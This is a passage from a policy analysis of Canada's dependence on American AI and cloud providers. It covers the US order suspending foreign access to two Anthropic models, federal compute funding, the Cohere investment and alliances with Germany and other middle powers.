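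The ban probably limits Canada less than it seems to, because storing data in Canada wouldn't by itself put it beyond the reach of American law. Requiring private companies to use Canadian-controlled providers would protect the data better, but it would discriminate against American suppliers and so conflict with the treaty's rules on trade in services. Government purchasing is therefore the tool Ottawa can use most freely.

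France already certifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud, which requires annual audits and legal and technical safeguards against demands from outside the EU. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed sovereignty criteria for the whole EU, along with procurement tools to reduce dependence. EconoTimes reported that in a memo of 23 November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act and argued that other countries were using worries about it to justify policies that could disadvantage American companies, citing France, the EU and Malaysia as examples. Canada could expect the same complaint about a strict standard, even where CUSMA permits one.

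### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer, Americans included, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall.

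Canada had obtained access to Mythos only that month (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, which sells a Canadian alternative, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Carney was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to learn from it and diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

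The controls on Fable lasted eighteen days. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the model was returning worldwide, but it restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations approved by the US government, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Those terms left out the Canadian government. Anthropic also promised to let US authorities test its most advanced models before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

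The order depended on who the user was, so Canadian data centres and encryption keys would not have kept the models available. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers, but that did not help either. The episode is strong evidence that Washington can withdraw an American AI service from allies within hours, but weaker evidence about cloud storage. The order covered two new models, and most users could return to an older one that afternoon, whereas a hospital that lost its records system would have no comparable fallback. Cutting off an ally's hospitals would also be far more hostile than recalling a model over a security flaw.

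American officials reject the idea of a "kill switch". In a cable of 16 July, Rubio told diplomats that the government had no "magic button" and that "pausing narrow uses" of a technology didn't amount to one, according to *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But "narrow" is a poor description of an order that stopped every use by every foreigner. Christophe Grudler, a European lawmaker, said the episode proved that the US had a real kill switch and was "more than willing to use it". He was right that the US has this power, at least over AI models, but a single order that Washington largely reversed within three weeks is weak evidence of its willingness to use it.

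The hybrid tier should have a second model ready, preferably one downloaded and run on machines in Canada, so that a supplier can't switch it off remotely. American companies may also become less eager to supply the tier. In November 2026 Trump vowed to tax those that build data centres in other countries, without explaining how or under what authority, according to a caption in Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law* (2026). Such a tax could raise the price of American capacity in Canada or discourage companies from adding more, though it wouldn't shut off existing services.

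## Did federal spending and purchasing reduce dependence on American firms?

As far as anyone could measure by the end of 2026, federal spending and purchasing had done little to reduce dependence on American firms. Ottawa had promised several billion dollars for Canadian computing and Canadian AI companies, but much of the computing capacity hadn't been built yet. American firms still far outnumbered Canadian ones as suppliers of the government's own AI systems. The spending did more to support Canadian ownership, though the largest deal was with a company that still needed American chips.

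### The $2 billion compute strategy

The main computing programme predates Solomon's post. The 2024 budget set aside $2 billion over five years, which the federal industry department's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides into three parts. Up to $700 million goes to the AI Compute Challenge, which supports commercial AI data centres. Up to $1 billion goes to public supercomputing. The remaining $300 million is for the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing time.

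These programmes have different rules about foreign firms. The new public supercomputer must be Canadian-owned and located in Canada. The Compute Challenge's listed objectives include affordable computing and the growth of Canadian AI companies, but not Canadian ownership of the data centres. Solomon told senators that the Access Fund gives more support to companies that use Canadian computing, which suggests that companies using American clouds still get some support.

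The November 2025 budget provided $925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure. Signal49's *The Future is Now* welcomed this as an addition to the compute strategy, but The Dais' *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* (2025) calculated that almost 90% of the budget's direct AI funding wasn't new, because $800 million of it came from money announced in 2024. The strategy had included $1 billion for public computing, of which $200 million was for quick upgrades, so the $800 million is probably the remainder. If so, the 2025 budget added about $126 million, and the two budgets together provided roughly $2.13 billion rather than $2.9 billion.

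The supercomputer's funding is also easy to count twice, because it is already part of the $2.13 billion. It was originally $705 million, but by April 2026 it had grown to about $890 million, spread over seven years, according to BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer*. The larger figure draws on both budgets, according to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ*.

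| Programme | Sum | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Access Fund | $300 million | $66 million for 44 projects by May 2026 |
| Upgrades to existing public systems | $200 million | Named recipients for $175 million |
| Public supercomputer | About $890 million | Applications opened in April 2026 |
| AI Compute Challenge | Up to $700 million | Solomon was still "building" the fund in April 2026 |

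The Government of Canada (2026) announced the Access Fund's awards about eleven months after applications opened. They averaged $1.5 million per project, which can matter a great deal to a start-up, but the money pays for renting computing capacity rather than building it. The upgrades have probably done the most to add public capacity quickly. The OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP)* (2026) lists $85 million for the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which manages computing for researchers, $60 million for the national AI institutes and $30 million for a health-data platform called VITAL.

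The supercomputer will take longer. Ottawa stopped taking statements of interest in May 2025 but didn't open applications until 15 April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). The winner has 18 months from signing a funding agreement to deliver "significant" service. Solomon told the Senate he would choose a winner in 2026, and an agreement signed that December would put the deadline in mid-2028. Applicants couldn't avoid foreign chips and aren't expected to, but they must explain how they will manage the risk of relying on them.

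Some in the industry thought Ottawa shouldn't pay for data centres at all. Before the 2025 budget, Simon Ahdoot, chief executive of the Montreal company Hypertec, told The Logic there was plenty of private money for AI and that the government could help most by underwriting loans. Bell's John Watson wanted the government to commit to buying computing from Canadian-owned providers. The government has since moved closer to these ideas. Its November 2026 budget proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). The backing is still only a proposal, but 500 megawatts would be more than a third of the data-centre capacity Canada had running in September 2025.

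### Cohere, from memorandum to federal stake

In December 2024, Cohere received the first large federal commitment under the compute strategy, up to $240 million of the $2 billion. The money was for Cohere's computing at the CoreWeave data centre, so the "sovereign" compute programme was helping to pay an American operator. That makes sense if the aim is to build up a Canadian company, but it did little to reduce dependence on American suppliers.

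In their August 2025 memorandum on purchasing, the government and Cohere agreed to look for uses of the company's AI in the public service and to develop Canada's capacity to sell AI abroad, but the government didn't commit to buying anything. In April 2026, Solomon was still telling senators that they would see results "very soon as we procure from them", according to the Senate of Canada transcript. He had a similar memorandum with Coveo, a Quebec software company. These agreements may have helped the companies gain access to federal departments, but they didn't guarantee either company any revenue.

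Carney went much further on 29 October 2026 at Mila, Montreal's AI institute, where he committed the government to buying up to $1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. Scott (2026), in *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, called this probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company. The headline of Trinh (2026), *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, is slightly premature, because the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described only a planned investment in the official announcement, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*. Ottawa will invest in stages, with regular reports on whether the company is keeping its promises.

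Those promises are more specific than anything in the memorandum. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in the country. It must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, invest in Canadian research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The announcement specifies where the new computing capacity must be, but not who must own or run it. Cohere could meet the condition by renting from CoreWeave again. Chips account for much of the cost of an AI data centre, and the leading seller, Nvidia, is investing in Cohere alongside the government. Some of Ottawa's investment in Cohere is therefore likely to go to an American supplier.

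The deal doesn't give Canada control of the company either. Cohere was trying to raise $7 billion at a $35.7 billion valuation, according to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026), so $1.6 billion would buy roughly 4%. Cohere has more than 60 investors, including Germany's Schwarz Group. Scott reported that other investors were asking what milestones Cohere had to meet and what control the government would get. A 4% shareholder can't stop much by voting, so Ottawa's influence will depend on the staged payments and any special rights in the contract. The published conditions require Cohere to keep its headquarters in Canada but don't require majority Canadian ownership.

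The investment could still reduce dependence by keeping a Canadian alternative in business. Customers who had Cohere's models on their own machines could have kept using them when the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Cohere says it has 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier, and its clients include the Royal Bank of Canada and the Japanese technology company Fujitsu. That figure doesn't show how many customers have stopped using an American product, and many large organisations use several AI products.

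### The Quantum Champions Program

Canada competed more directly with Washington over quantum computing. Several Canadian companies took part in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to find out whether any company could build a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which can correct its own errors. Such a machine might break much of the encryption now protecting data. Solomon told the Senate that a company reaching the third stage could get $300 million, and then another US$300 million to move its headquarters to the United States.

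Canada responded by launching the Quantum Champions Program in December 2025. Solomon said its first stage was worth more than the first two American stages combined, and that four core companies were taking part. He described the terms broadly, saying that whenever a company accepted money, "the goal" was to keep its headquarters, intellectual property and ownership in Canada.

This goes further than the Cohere deal because it includes ownership. It also answers the "farm team" complaint better than a general subsidy would, since Ottawa could identify the rival offer and set its terms to compete with it. But a goal is weaker than a binding condition, and Solomon didn't say what would happen if a company took the money and later sold itself to an American buyer.

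"We have kept them here," he told the senators. That was true in April 2026, but the largest American payments come at the third stage. He said only that the Canadian programme "will rival" the American one as it develops. The programme may keep valuable companies in Canada, but it won't reduce the government's reliance on American AI and cloud services for years, if ever.

### What the government buys

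Federal purchasing is a better test of dependence, because the government chooses its own suppliers. At the same Senate session, Senator Colin Deacon said that outside vendors had developed nearly 40% of the federal government's AI systems, and that one in three of those systems held Canadians' personal information. Of the vendors, 19% were Canadian and close to 70% were American, and three hyperscalers made up a large part of the American group.

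Deacon's percentages are shares of vendors, not of dollars or systems. One small Canadian contractor counts as much as Microsoft, so the American share of spending could well be higher than 70%. The figures also leave out the roughly 60% of systems that public servants developed themselves, some of which may run on American clouds. In *Canada invests $2 billion in AI*, the consultancy Onepoint puts federal spending on American cloud services at more than $1.3 billion since 2021. Onepoint is a secondary source for this government figure, but the scale is plausible.

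Solomon didn't dispute the figures. He replied that Deacon had identified the core problem and that Canada had "to move from reliance to resilience". He said the government now recognised that it needed options, and that he was working with two other ministers to change the purchasing rules so that departments could try Canadian products sooner. He also mentioned the Buy Canadian policy, the memoranda and the Access Fund. He didn't say how large the Canadian share should become, or by when. Deacon answered that the best thing a business can get is revenue, not grants or investments.

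A large federal contract brings in money, shows other customers that a product works, and may directly replace an American supplier. A subsidy helps a company compete for such work but doesn't guarantee it any. CUSMA also leaves Ottawa the most freedom to set its own data rules when it is purchasing.

American companies were meanwhile spending far more than Ottawa. In December 2025 Microsoft announced it would invest more than $7.5 billion in Canada over two years and pledged to protect the country's digital sovereignty, partly by keeping Canadian data in Canada. The investment is about three and a half times what the 2024 and 2025 budgets provided for AI computing over a longer period.

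Microsoft's plan will give Canadians more computing capacity in Canada, and its pledge may make the company more willing to resist an American order. But the pledge can't change who owns Microsoft or excuse it from obeying US law if it resists and loses. The two programmes also work against each other, so Ottawa can build Canadian capacity every year and still see the American share of the market rise.

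### AI for All and its critics

When Carney launched the national AI strategy on 4 June 2026, he acknowledged that Canada was "highly dependent on foreign suppliers" for computing, cloud services and data storage (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*). He warned that AI could be used as a weapon against the country. His purchasing rule was to build in Canada first, then partner with allies, and buy from abroad only after exhausting both options. The strategy would also make the government a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, according to *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026).

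If departments followed that rule strictly, Deacon's percentages would change a great deal. But Carney set no target for the Canadian share of federal AI purchases. He did set a target for AI adoption, from about one business in ten to nearly two thirds by 2034. If American suppliers keep roughly their present market share, they will sell much more to Canadian businesses if that target is met.

More than $2 billion of the strategy's money for domestic computing also came from existing commitments, according to iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Carney did promise an additional $700 million for the Access Fund, which is separate from the $700-million Compute Challenge. He also announced a $500-million Canadian Tech Growth Fund to buy stakes in promising AI companies. The target for proposed large data centres was 850 megawatts by 2030. At the launch, these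 plans had not yet produced any machines or signed investments.

Geist doubted that spending should be the main tool. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, he wrote that "spending money is the easy part" and that Canada "will never outspend the market on AI". He thought that replacing private investment wasted public money, though he supported the spending on health data and the commitment to open-source AI. He thought Ottawa's main job was to write good laws. He said sovereign infrastructure was "sovereignty theatre" without a privacy law strong enough to block foreign demands for data.

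Microsoft's investment supports his point about scale. But Ottawa doesn't have to outspend the market to give a hospital or a government department a Canadian choice. If an American court ordered a provider to produce data that a blocking law forbade it to hand over, the provider would have to break one law or the other. A blocking law also wouldn't keep a service running if Washington shut it off. Geist is right that the legal work was late. The government tabled a privacy bill eleven days after his criticism, long after it had begun funding infrastructure.

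Perspectives Journal's *Do Neoliberals Dream of AI Growth?* (2026) describes Carney's approach as trickle-down economics, in which public support for private companies is supposed to help everyone eventually. The article warns that this support will instead entrench American technology giants and Canada's own dominant technology and telecom companies. It argues that the government should develop long-term infrastructure rather than pursue short-term commercial gains.

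This criticism was too harsh on the original compute strategy, which reserved half its $2 billion for public systems, but it fits the later commitments better. The Compute Challenge, the enlarged Access Fund, the Tech Growth Fund and the Cohere stake together provide up to $3.8 billion for private companies or their computing, against about $1.1 billion for public computing. The comparison is rough because the government can resell shares but not subsidies. Public ownership would also leave Canada dependent on American chips, and progress on the public supercomputer has been slow. But public ownership would give the government control over who uses the machines and on what terms, which a 4% stake in Cohere does not.

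### Germany and the other middle powers

The government's answer to the problem of scale is to work with other middle powers, rich and capable countries that are much smaller than the United States or China. Solomon told senators that Canada didn't want "to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", a phrase he credited to Carney. The argument is that no middle power can afford every part of an AI industry, but several could share research, invest in one another's companies and give those companies a larger market. Reynolds reported that speakers at the ALL IN conference in September 2026 made a similar case for relying on trusted allies.

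By April 2026 Solomon had signed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany. Canada had also signed agreements on AI and digital services with the European Union in December 2025, and a technology initiative with India and Australia. Solomon described the practical work as sharing research, comparing national industries and finding chances for companies to invest together. This is useful groundwork, but he and Carney mentioned no joint budget when describing the German alliance.

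The most concrete link between Canada and Germany is a private deal. Cohere announced at ALL IN that it had signed a merger agreement with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, though the deal still needed regulatory approval, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). The acquisition was in its final steps when Carney announced the federal stake on the first day of a Canada–EU summit, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026). The merger should give Cohere a stronger base in Europe, where it has a major investor, Schwarz Group, and where governments have similar worries about American suppliers.

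A larger market could help Cohere survive without an American buyer, which federal contracts alone probably couldn't do. It would also make Canada depend more on Germany, though Germany is much less likely than the United States to use that dependence as leverage in a tariff dispute. The alliance does less to reduce dependence on American hardware, because Germany has no substitute for Nvidia's most advanced chips.
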